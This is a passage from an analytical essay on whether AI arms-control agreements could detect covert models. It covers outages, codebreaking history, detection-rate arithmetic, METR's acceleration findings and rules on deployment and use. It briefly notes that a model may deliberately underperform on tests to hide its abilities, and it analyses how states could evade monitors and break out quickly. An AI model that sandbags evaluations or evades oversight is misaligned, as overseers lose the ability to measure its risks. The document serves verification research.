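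Lawful AI finds serious flaws as well. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI helped uncover major vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and that a start-up used it to help find one in Java. Criminals are also learning to use groups of agents. A later edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's threat report, from November 2026, is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. As AI becomes more common in ordinary attacks, its presence becomes weaker evidence of a treaty violation.

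### The outages of November 2026

Investigators can also err at the start by seeing an attack where there was none. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, seven large organisations had serious computer failures. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. Failures at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed.

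Many people suspected that AI was involved in the outages. Mathis (2026) reports in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that the outages set off panic buying. But the American government said there was "zero" indication that they were linked or that anyone had caused them deliberately, according to Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). The companies that commented on the cause blamed ordinary faults, such as a hidden defect in a network fix at Microsoft and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase.

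AI did contribute indirectly to at least one failure. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that NSA systems had failed to restart after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert. If permitted AI keeps finding flaws, organisations will keep rushing out patches, and some will break things. Monitors will then have more innocent failures to rule out, which will make it easier for a real attacker to hide among them.

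A real but much less conspicuous attack came to light that month. On 24 November, a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that someone had broken into an unclassified CIA system. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that it was not clear who was responsible or what information they had obtained. The system handled open-source intelligence, which analysts might use to look for a covert model's effects.

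People can also make the opposite mistake and take an attack for an ordinary fault. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009 and 2010 while sending normal readings to the control room, which made the damage look like mechanical trouble. A security company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010, and outside researchers needed months more to work out its purpose. Journalists later named the United States and Israel as responsible, but neither government has officially admitted it.

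### What wartime codebreakers gave up to stay hidden

A state that expects investigators to look for its model can limit how it uses the model to avoid revealing it. The best-documented example of such restraint is Allied codebreaking in the Second World War. From 1940, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park regularly read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Germany could have ended this by changing its ciphers, so the Allies had to use the information without revealing that they had it.

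The British hid their codebreaking partly by providing other explanations for their attacks. Before attacking an Axis supply ship in the Mediterranean, they often flew a reconnaissance aircraft within sight of it so that the crew would report being spotted from the air. Special units delivered the decrypted messages to a few commanders, who were not supposed to act on them unless the enemy could attribute the action to another source.

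Some uses of wartime codebreaking needed no cover story. When the Admiralty steered a convoy around a group of U-boats, their crews saw only empty ocean, as they often did. A state could similarly use a covert model to repair its own software or avoid a trap in negotiations, and its rivals would see nothing unusual.

The restraint had drawbacks, though historians disagree about how serious they were. After capturing Enigma key lists in the spring of 1941, the Royal Navy hunted down the supply ships Germany had sent to support the battleship *Bismarck*. The Admiralty left two off its list of targets to avoid suspicion, but British warships came across both by chance. In Crete that May, the Allied commander, Bernard Freyberg, had decrypts about the coming German airborne invasion but left a vital airfield weakly defended. His son later argued that the secrecy rules had prevented him from moving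 troops there. Other historians think he misread the messages and expected the main attack to come by sea.

The most famous story of a sacrifice made to keep codebreaking secret is probably a myth. According to the story, which spread in the 1970s, Winston Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry in November 1940 to hide the fact that Britain had broken German codes. The surviving evidence suggests that he expected the raid to hit London.

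The Allies kept most of the advantage of codebreaking despite rationing its use. Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran who became the official historian of British intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the war by at least two years.

The German navy investigated suspected leaks after losing supply ships in 1941, and again in August 1943, when military intelligence passed on a report from Switzerland that the Allies were reading U-boat messages. Each time it decided that Enigma was secure and blamed other causes, such as spies, radar and captured documents. The investigators included the people responsible for the navy's ciphers, who had reason to trust their own work.

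German suspicion came closest to being decisive in February 1942, when the Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor. Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, had been worried about security. The change kept the Allies from reading the Atlantic U-boat messages for about ten months, while merchant ship losses rose. But Germany had not concluded that the Allies were reading Enigma, and it kept using the machine until the end of the war. Britain made a similar mistake, taking until June 1943 to replace a convoy cipher that German codebreakers had been reading for more than a year.

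A treaty partner might do better than the German navy, since it would be looking for violations and could ask for an inspection without being certain. But the cheater would have less to lose than the codebreakers in one respect, because a covert model would still work after other states began to suspect it, whereas a suspicious enemy could make the codebreakers' methods useless by changing its ciphers.

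A state would have reason to ration its use of a covert model, because each operation adds to the risk of exposure. Suppose, using invented figures, that victims notice half of a state's cyber operations, recognise AI in half of those, and can rule out permitted models in a tenth of the cases where they recognise AI. The chance that any one operation exposes the covert model is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5 per cent. If the operations are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 12 per cent for five operations, 53 per cent for 30 (the number of targets in the Claude campaign) and 92 per cent for 100. Real operations would not be independent, because investigators who misread one attack might misread the next in the same way. Still, a state that saved its model for a few valuable targets could probably keep the risk fairly low, and much lower than if it used the model against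 everyone.

### Weapons still have to be built

If the state uses its model to design weapons, it still has to build and test prototypes, produce the weapons in quantity, and train its armed forces to use them. These steps produce the same kinds of signs that exposed earlier arms violations, such as flight tests and launch sites. They also take time. The United States chose a company to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Faster design work would have removed only part of that delay.

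But physical weapons can stay secret for years. The American F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. The Air Force flew it mostly at night from a remote base in Nevada and did not acknowledge its existence until November 1988.

Even when other states see a new weapon, it doesn't show them that a covert model helped to design it. An unusually quiet submarine could be the result of good engineering, stolen plans or permitted AI. A long series of such surprises in unrelated fields would be more suspicious, but a state could avoid that pattern by fielding only one or two. Rivals that saw the weapon could at least begin working on a response, whatever its origin.

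Many improvements leave even fewer signs because they are only software. A state could improve its missiles' guidance, its radars' ability to pick out targets, or its drones' tactics without changing how they look. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army sent new software to its Patriot anti-missile batteries while they were in action, and nobody could have seen the difference by looking at a launcher. Flight tests might reveal some of these improvements, but a state could do much of the testing in simulation.

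Military planning and cyber operations have no manufacturing stage. A state can write a war plan and rehearse it on a computer without moving any units. Large exercises might reveal unfamiliar tactics, but officers can invent those too. The victim of a cyber operation therefore has only the traces in its own network as evidence, and the target of a war plan has almost no evidence before the war.

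### Waiting for one decisive blow

A state could ration use so strictly that it saved the model for a single attack, such as disabling a rival's communications and air defences at the start of a war. The victim would notice the attack immediately and might soon infer from its speed and breadth that AI was involved, but only after the damage was done.

Such an attack would probably need preparation, which the victim would have some chance of discovering. Hackers usually have to get into important networks beforehand and stay there unnoticed. In February 2024 American agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had done this in critical infrastructure, apparently to be able to disrupt services in a crisis. The agencies found the intruders in peacetime, but in some networks the group had kept its access for at least five years. A capable covert model might also shorten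 the preparation from years to days by finding new ways in when the state needed them.

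## Would detection come in time to matter?

If a covert model went unnoticed for as long as Volt Typhoon did, detection could come too late to be useful. Premise 4 of the second-chance argument requires timely detection, early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator benefits.

Five events determine whether detection is timely:

1. First use: the state starts running the covert model.
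2. First sign: someone outside the project notices something odd, such as a small building with too much cooling equipment.
3. Confident attribution: the other parties are sure enough that a forbidden model is the cause to act on it.
4. Response: they stop or offset the violation, for example with sanctions, inspectors or force.
5. Decisive advantage: the state has gained so much that the others can no longer stop it or catch up.

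Detection is timely only if the response takes effect before the covert model gives its user a decisive advantage. Attribution and response can take longer than the search. In 1962 President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba a week after analysts found Soviet missiles in aerial photographs. The United States took about two and a half years to go from its first concern about Russia's 9M729 cruise missile to a formal accusation, and Russia fielded the missile anyway. A covert model would probably be more like the 9M729, because no single photograph would prove that it was in use.

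### A constant rate of detection

Suppose the other parties detect covert models at a constant rate of 5 per cent a month, and that detection here means confident attribution. The probability that they have detected a model within *t* months of first use is:

1 − e^(−0.05*t*)

where e is about 2.718. This gives 26 per cent after 6 months, 45 per cent after 12 and 70 per cent after 24.

Suppose the advantage becomes decisive at month 9 and a response takes 3 months. Detection after month 6 comes too late, so only the 26 per cent chance of detection by then counts. The 70 per cent chance of catching the model within two years does not help the other parties, except perhaps as a deterrent.

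| Change to the example | Time available for detection | Chance of timely detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 26% |
| The 5% is the rate of first signs, and attribution takes 2 more months | 4 months | 18% |
| The response takes 1 month instead of 3 | 8 months | 33% |
| The rate of detection doubles to 10% a month | 6 months | 45% |
| The advantage becomes decisive after 24 months | 21 months | 65% |
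| The advantage becomes decisive after 10 years | 117 months | Over 99% |

For a 90 per cent chance within six months, the rate would have to be about 38 per cent a month.

A constant rate is probably too optimistic, since a state would start cautiously and leave more traces as it used the model more. If the rate rose steadily from zero to 10 per cent a month over the first year, the chance of detection would still be 45 per cent by month 12, but only 14 per cent by month 6.

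The time available for detection also depends on how the model is used to gain an advantage. It ranges from years for economic production to perhaps none for a single attack at the start of a war. It is harder to estimate for AI research, because nobody knows how quickly that would produce an advantage.

### AI research kept in-house

A covert model is hardest to detect by its effects when a state uses it internally for AI research. This use has no customers or victims, and it produces another model, which the state can also keep secret.

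The gains may also compound, as each model helps build a better one. Suppose a covert project improves its models at twice the ordinary pace. In two years it makes four years' worth of ordinary progress. If its speed also doubles every year, it makes almost nine years' worth in the same time. A three-month delay in attribution would let the project make six or seven months' worth of extra progress at the start, but 22 months' worth in the last three months of the second year.

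But because the experiments take so many chips, monitors would have a better chance of finding the hardware than of noticing the results.

### What METR found with access

The best evidence on this kind of use comes from a company that was not hiding it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests leading AI models, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and researchers who could explain them. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR studied staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

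Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear answers that someone can grade, so the finding may not extend to open-ended work. The team said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The published part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. That figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's assumptions about task difficulty, and Lorica reports that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for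 about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's public account was also less informative than it could have been. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It considered the public wording an understatement and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

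METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier METR review (2026) criticised the company's February report for missing the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

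METR published its assessment about 13 months after the period when the faster pace began. If a covert project had sped up on the same schedule and gained a decisive advantage by month 9, an assessment like this would have come four months too late, even with the project's cooperation. The comparison is a little unfair, because METR began its study only in August and Anthropic had published its own estimates before November. Treaty monitors would also have an easier job in one respect. They would only have to show that a forbidden model existed, not measure how much it was speeding up research, and the internal records METR saw would have revealed such a model immediately.

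### What an outsider would have seen

An outsider without METR's access could have plotted the scores of Anthropic's public models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that these scores alone could support the view that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-off jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models make that view much harder to believe.

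The size of the change is open to dispute even with some of the internal scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace about 1.6 times the earlier one also fitted quite well. dprkay suspected that the pace had doubled only recently, but thought the whole pattern might be noise. Testing the public models directly might not have settled the matter either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

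Revenue gave a mixed signal. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year for some time, and OpenAI three- or fourfold. Combined growth was speeding up largely because Anthropic's share of the total was rising.

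Anthropic reported how much Mythos had increased its staff's productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described the company's statements as almost the only direct public evidence of acceleration. The public could not try the model. Thomas Kwa later used Anthropic's published figures on code output to estimate how much AI was helping its researchers, but noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. Researchers can produce far more code without their research speeding up as much, for instance if they still take as long to decide which experiments to run.

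All these clues depended on a company that sells its models and publishes information about them. A covert project would have no public models or revenue, and presumably no reports on its staff's productivity. Outsiders would have to look for its chips, power and people. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation, which would help them find the chips and power.

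People inside a covert project would notice the model speeding up their work. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. An informant could pass on remarks like these long before outsiders had anything to measure. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the company's speed-up came from AI, so a single informant might be misleading.

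### Why a tenfold change inside can look like a doubling

The staff's estimate of 12 and METR's estimate of 2 may be compatible. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why research labour has to speed up much more than overall progress does. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

In Cotra's account, a model's abilities depend on the computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If the computing grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers need both labour and computing for experiments to find better methods. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

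rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, improving the methods two to three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so they would need still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is a factor of about ten.

A covert project could therefore transform how its researchers work before its models improved at a rate that looked extraordinary to monitors. The project also couldn't make up for a shortage of chips just by adding agents, since a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up the search for better methods only tenfold.

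### The case that a hidden project would be slow

The AI Futures Project is much less worried about the speed of a covert project. Its Plan A can delay superintelligence for so long partly because of the estimate, reported by Astral Codex Ten, that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten treats the estimate as a deadline for the parties to get what they want from the deal.

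The original scenario is consistent with that deadline, since the AI Futures Project puts superintelligence 11 years after the 2029 deal. Without the deal, it says, superintelligence would have come within about a year, in 2030. In an online discussion, one of the scenario's writers argued that a covert project would be slow because computing power is a key driver of progress. Even the scenario's project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have very little computing power compared with the rest of the world, which would be using about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI research.

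Cotra's formula can be used as a rough check, though the AI Futures Project used a different method. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have 1/200 of the computing power that the rest of the world was using for AI research. If it somehow had as much research labour as everyone else combined, it would improve its methods at 1/14 of their pace. If its labour were also 1/200 of theirs, as it might be if AI agents did all the work, it would improve them at 1/200 of their pace.

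| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years to make 12 months of the world's progress | Years to make 3 months of the world's progress |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 to 200 | 3.5 to 50 |
| 1.5 million | 8 to 67 | 2 to 17 |
| 3 million (1.5% of the world total) | 6 to 33 | 1.4 to 8 |

The shorter times assume equal labour, which favours the cheater. The table also leaves out the effect of a covert project's smaller training runs, which would slow it further. On these assumptions, "more than a decade" is a reasonable estimate for a project that has 1.5 per cent of the world's chips and needs to make 12 months of progress, but the lower end of the range is well below a decade.

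If the estimate is right, even poor monitoring could be good enough. With a detection rate of only 1 per cent a month, the other parties would have a 69 per cent chance of catching a ten-year project with at least three months left to respond. With a rate of 5 per cent a month, they would have only a 26 per cent chance of catching a nine-month project with the same time left. The time a hidden project needs to produce results therefore matters at least as much as the others' ability to detect it.

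### What could make it faster

The estimate depends heavily on how advanced AI is when the deal starts. If the world is three months from superintelligence instead of a year, the covert project has only a quarter as far to go. The AI Futures Project published its scenario in July 2026, before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the assessment led many people to expect faster progress and that the AI Futures Project issued new timelines in response. If progress before a deal is faster than the scenario assumes, a deal signed in 2029 might leave a covert project with much less to do, or come too late.

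Hidden chips matter too, but under the equal-labour assumption, tripling them from 500,000 to 1.5 million shortens the project only from 14 years to 8, whereas a proportional reduction would shorten it to about 5.

Third, the answer depends on how many new algorithms reach the project. Plan A makes all AI research public, so the covert project can copy whatever the rest of the world discovers. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out a drawback of the plan's reliance on more chips instead of new algorithms. An easy breakthrough that somebody eventually finds will have a larger effect if the world has built many more chips by then. A covert project could use the breakthrough only on its own chips, unless it took over others.

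Another commenter in that discussion wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research and to place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Lukas Finnveden objected that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, and that each could secretly break the deal by running many superintelligent systems. Finnveden saw two possible answers. Both governments might be so convinced of the danger that they would refuse to run the systems even if the other could do so undetected, but this would take much more conviction than signing a deal that each could check. Or the restrictions might be meant only to delay the discovery of such an algorithm. The commenter replied that delay was the main benefit, and that discovering the algorithm would still be very bad news.

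Plan A faces a problem similar to the one Finnveden raised, though he was not criticising Plan A. Research is published under Plan A, so every government would have the algorithm, and a government with enough hidden chips to run it could skip most of the years in the table. The time between first use and decisive advantage might shrink to weeks, and the project might need so few chips that a search would miss them. The AI Futures Project's plan to slow algorithmic progress makes this less likely, but a breakthrough could still happen.

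Gradual progress could eventually have the same result. Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms may improve until university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. A covert project could then run on a few scattered supercomputers, and states could rely on an agreement only if they trusted one another.

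## Can an agreement restrict deployment and use instead of training?

An agreement that limits training gets harder to enforce as the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls. States could instead allow any training and restrict how the resulting models are deployed and used. Monitors would then have no forbidden training run to look for, so they would lose their first chance to catch a violation and would have to detect the model in use.

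Such an agreement could contain four kinds of rule:

- Tests before deployment: nobody may put a model into wide use until it has passed agreed tests.
- Caps on scale: a state may run a model, but only on a limited number of chips or machines.
- Bans on particular uses: a state may run a model for anything except certain forbidden purposes.
- Limits on internal use: a developer or government may not use a model freely even inside its own organisation.

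The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does the reverse, limiting training and leaving existing models in use.

### Tests before deployment

Baker and colleagues give a hypothetical rule of this kind as an example of what states might want to verify. Developers would have to measure how much a new leading model helped people obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk looked unmanageable, large-scale deployment would halt until further tests showed that the developer had dealt with it.

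Monitors would need to know that the tests were sound, that the model in use was the one that had passed, and that no untested model was running at scale. Technical checks on inference could help with the last two, at least in declared data centres. It is harder to know whether the tests were sound. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may deliberately do badly to hide its abilities, and a state could train it to do so. Baker and colleagues add that verifying a test score doesn't show whether the test addresses the danger that worries governments.

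A state caught deploying an untested model would still have the weights. Governments can sometimes get a model withdrawn quickly. On 13 June 2026, according to the Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes' notice to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most capable models. But Anthropic is a company subject to US law, whereas a cheating state would have no such authority above it.

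How much a deployment restriction covers also depends on what counts as deployment. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch, and that Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. If deployment means public release, a state could use a model for espionage for years without deploying it.

### Caps on scale

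To enforce a cap, monitors have to count the chips that run a model or the tokens it produces, but they don't have to judge what the answers are for.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario includes a cap on AI in industry, described in a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. The countries in the deal confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they do data centres. They also let production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

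Monitors can see factories and robots far more easily than weights, so this rule works well for economic production. It would do little to limit smaller uses, because they need so little compute. One-thousandth of 5 billion H100-equivalents is 5 million, which is 500 times what the fleet of 200,000 agents needs.

The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States, while the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

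If monitors catch a state exceeding its cap, the state can scale back. It keeps the model and whatever the extra machines produced, and it keeps the machines unless the agreement requires it to give them up.

### Bans on particular uses

The best-known statement of this kind between rival powers concerns nuclear weapons. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two presidents agreed in Lima in November 2024 on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made the statement about nuclear weapons. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary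 made the same point.

The readout does not define human control or mention any verification. A monitor would have to inspect each country's nuclear command system, which neither would allow, and a later software change could remove the human step. A violator would keep its weapons, computers and models. The commitment may still hold, because neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf. The wording also allows AI to interpret warnings or recommend an attack, provided that a person decides.

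The European Union has gone further in law. Its AI Act has prohibited some practices since February 2025, including certain kinds of social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of any AI system that produces realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban does not apply with the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

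National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The public can submit complaints. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October. One day is too short to judge a law, but these sites need public visitors, so they are far easier to find than an intelligence service using a covert model.

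The EU ban also applies to the tools themselves. Providers may not put an AI system on the market without adequate safeguards against producing such material (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that removing images after the harm was done was "not nearly enough". But an operator who pays a fine may still have a copy of the model and can try again under another name.

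The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover most government cyber operations, military planning or intelligence work.

### Limits on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have nearly identical wording on internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues. Both laws require each developer of leading models to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must review its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also report on these risks "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule".

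Neither law sets a minimum standard for a developer's plan. The EU's Code of Practice requires more detail, but only from companies that sign it. Signatories must tell the AI Office "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development of other models. It is unclear whether the AI Act itself covers purely internal use.

These are mostly duties to plan and report, and a treaty would need limits. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A proposes one such limit, a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems that automate AI research quickly produce much more capable successors.

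To enforce a limit on using AI for AI research, monitors would need records of who gave the model which tasks, or would have to look for the experiments that the research requires. Many of those experiments are training runs, so looking for them would mean monitoring training again. A state that breaks this rule also keeps more of what it gained than if it had broken the others, because its researchers can't unlearn a better training method. By the time monitors catch the state, it may have a stronger model than the one they were looking for.

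### Which of these rules have any verification?

Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" during the country's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- "AI does what we want", and people can "tell when it is going wrong and step in".
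- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers are "open about what they know and quick to report incidents".
- "[I]ndependent experts can check developers are managing those risks".
- The public can be confident that AI is "a force for good, not harm" and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. The announcement provides for checks on developers but does not describe how one state would check another.

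| Example | Kind of rule | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | Ban on a use | None |
| EU ban on nudification | Ban on a use, with duties on providers | Complaints and investigations by EU and national authorities |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Duties on internal use | Mainly developers' own reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Duties on internal use and testing | Reports to the AI Office from signatories |
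| Hypothetical halt by Baker and colleagues | Tests before deployment | Six proposed layers, of which the technical ones are not ready |
| Plan A's economic zones | Cap on scale | Monitoring between states, in a scenario |
| Manchester Compact | Mostly testing and oversight | Proposed independent checks on developers |

None of the measures in force lets one state check another's secret use of AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governments could turn broad aims into concrete claims that others can check. "Human control" is a broad aim that would need to be made concrete in this way. The paper considers three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says some of the available methods are more mature than others. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin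 and Kelly (2026) are more confident that independent auditors could verify constraints on both development and deployment.

### From banning use to banning possession

States have tried restricting the use of a weapon without restricting its possession. After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still develop, make and store them. The protocol had no inspectors, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made it closer to a promise not to use the weapons first.

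In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them against one another in battle, probably in large part because each feared retaliation. The Geneva Protocol's ban on using gas failed where the victim couldn't retaliate with gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, although all four countries had joined the protocol. United Nations experts confirmed chemical attacks on Iran in 1984, in time for other states to act, but those states did very little and Iraq continued the attacks until the war ended in 1988.

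President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted their military value and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The United States also had reason to discourage a weapon that poorer states could make cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development, production and possession, followed in 1972. This fits a pattern described by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which states tend to resist bans on weapons that have proved militarily useful (CNAS, 2022).

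But the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system. One reason, according to War on the Rocks, is that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Later talks on inspections also broke down over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

Governments did not agree to ban possession of chemical weapons until 1993. Iraq's chemical attacks, including one that killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja in 1988, had shown that a ban on use gave little protection, and governments feared that more states were acquiring the weapons. The end of the Cold War made it easier to act. The Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand to keep a small stock until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined. The chemical industry helped negotiators design inspections that would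 protect its trade secrets.

According to AMC Insights (2026), about 100 international civil servants enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stocks. The convention lets factories keep toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. An AI treaty could try something similar with models, but limiting the number of copies would achieve little, because a state can turn one copy of the weights into thousands.

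Some bans on use have fared better. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not owning them. It seems to have held fairly well. CNAS notes that narrow, clearly defined bans are more likely to work, and armies have many other ways to disable an enemy. A ban on using AI for espionage or military planning would have neither advantage.

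### Why restrict use at all?

The main argument for restricting use is that it deals with harm directly. The same model can help design a medicine or a nerve agent, and a limit on training blocks both. If an agreement restricted only use, scientists could keep building stronger models for medicine or mathematics, and states might be more willing to sign it.

Monitors would also need less access to training code and data, the secrets a rival would most like to steal. But they would have to look at other sensitive material. Checking for a forbidden purpose may mean reading customers' requests or government plans, which isn't necessary when checking the size of a training run.

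A ban on use also applies however a model was made, so it covers models that predate the agreement and models trained with too little computing power to break a training limit. Hugging Face showed within days that AI agents had broken into its systems, but could not identify their model. If a treaty banned attacks by AI agents, attribution would be easier because investigators would need to identify only the state responsible, not the model or how it was trained.

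However, every lawful training run creates another ready-to-use model that somebody could misuse or steal. Delaney and colleagues point out that once a thief has copied the weights, the developer loses all control of them and the thief can remove the safeguards. A treaty partner that follows every rule might still have its strongest model stolen by a state or criminal group that ignores the rules.

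### A state that trains lawfully and then breaks out

The arguments on both sides look different if a state follows the rules while training the strongest model it can, then breaks out by putting the model to a forbidden use. In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to extend this from two or three months to at least a year.

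With a finished AI model, breakout could take minutes. Suppose a state has 290,000 H100-equivalents in about 36,000 servers, and a model with 100 billion parameters. Stored at 8-bit precision, the weights take up 100 gigabytes, which one server can send to another in 80 seconds over a 10-gigabit link. If each server that has the weights passes them on, the number of copies doubles every 80 seconds, and every server has one after 16 rounds:

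16 × 80 seconds ≈ 21 minutes

The state could then run several million agents, by the earlier formula. It might need much longer to decide what they should do.

| Rule the state breaks | What it already has | Time until forbidden use can begin |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Chips and weaker models | About 100 days after starting a run of 10^27 operations, or one day for 10^25 |
| Tests before deployment | A finished but untested model | Minutes to hours |
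| Cap on scale | A model running on some of its chips | Minutes to hours |
| Ban on a use | A model in full operation | Almost none, since only the instructions change |
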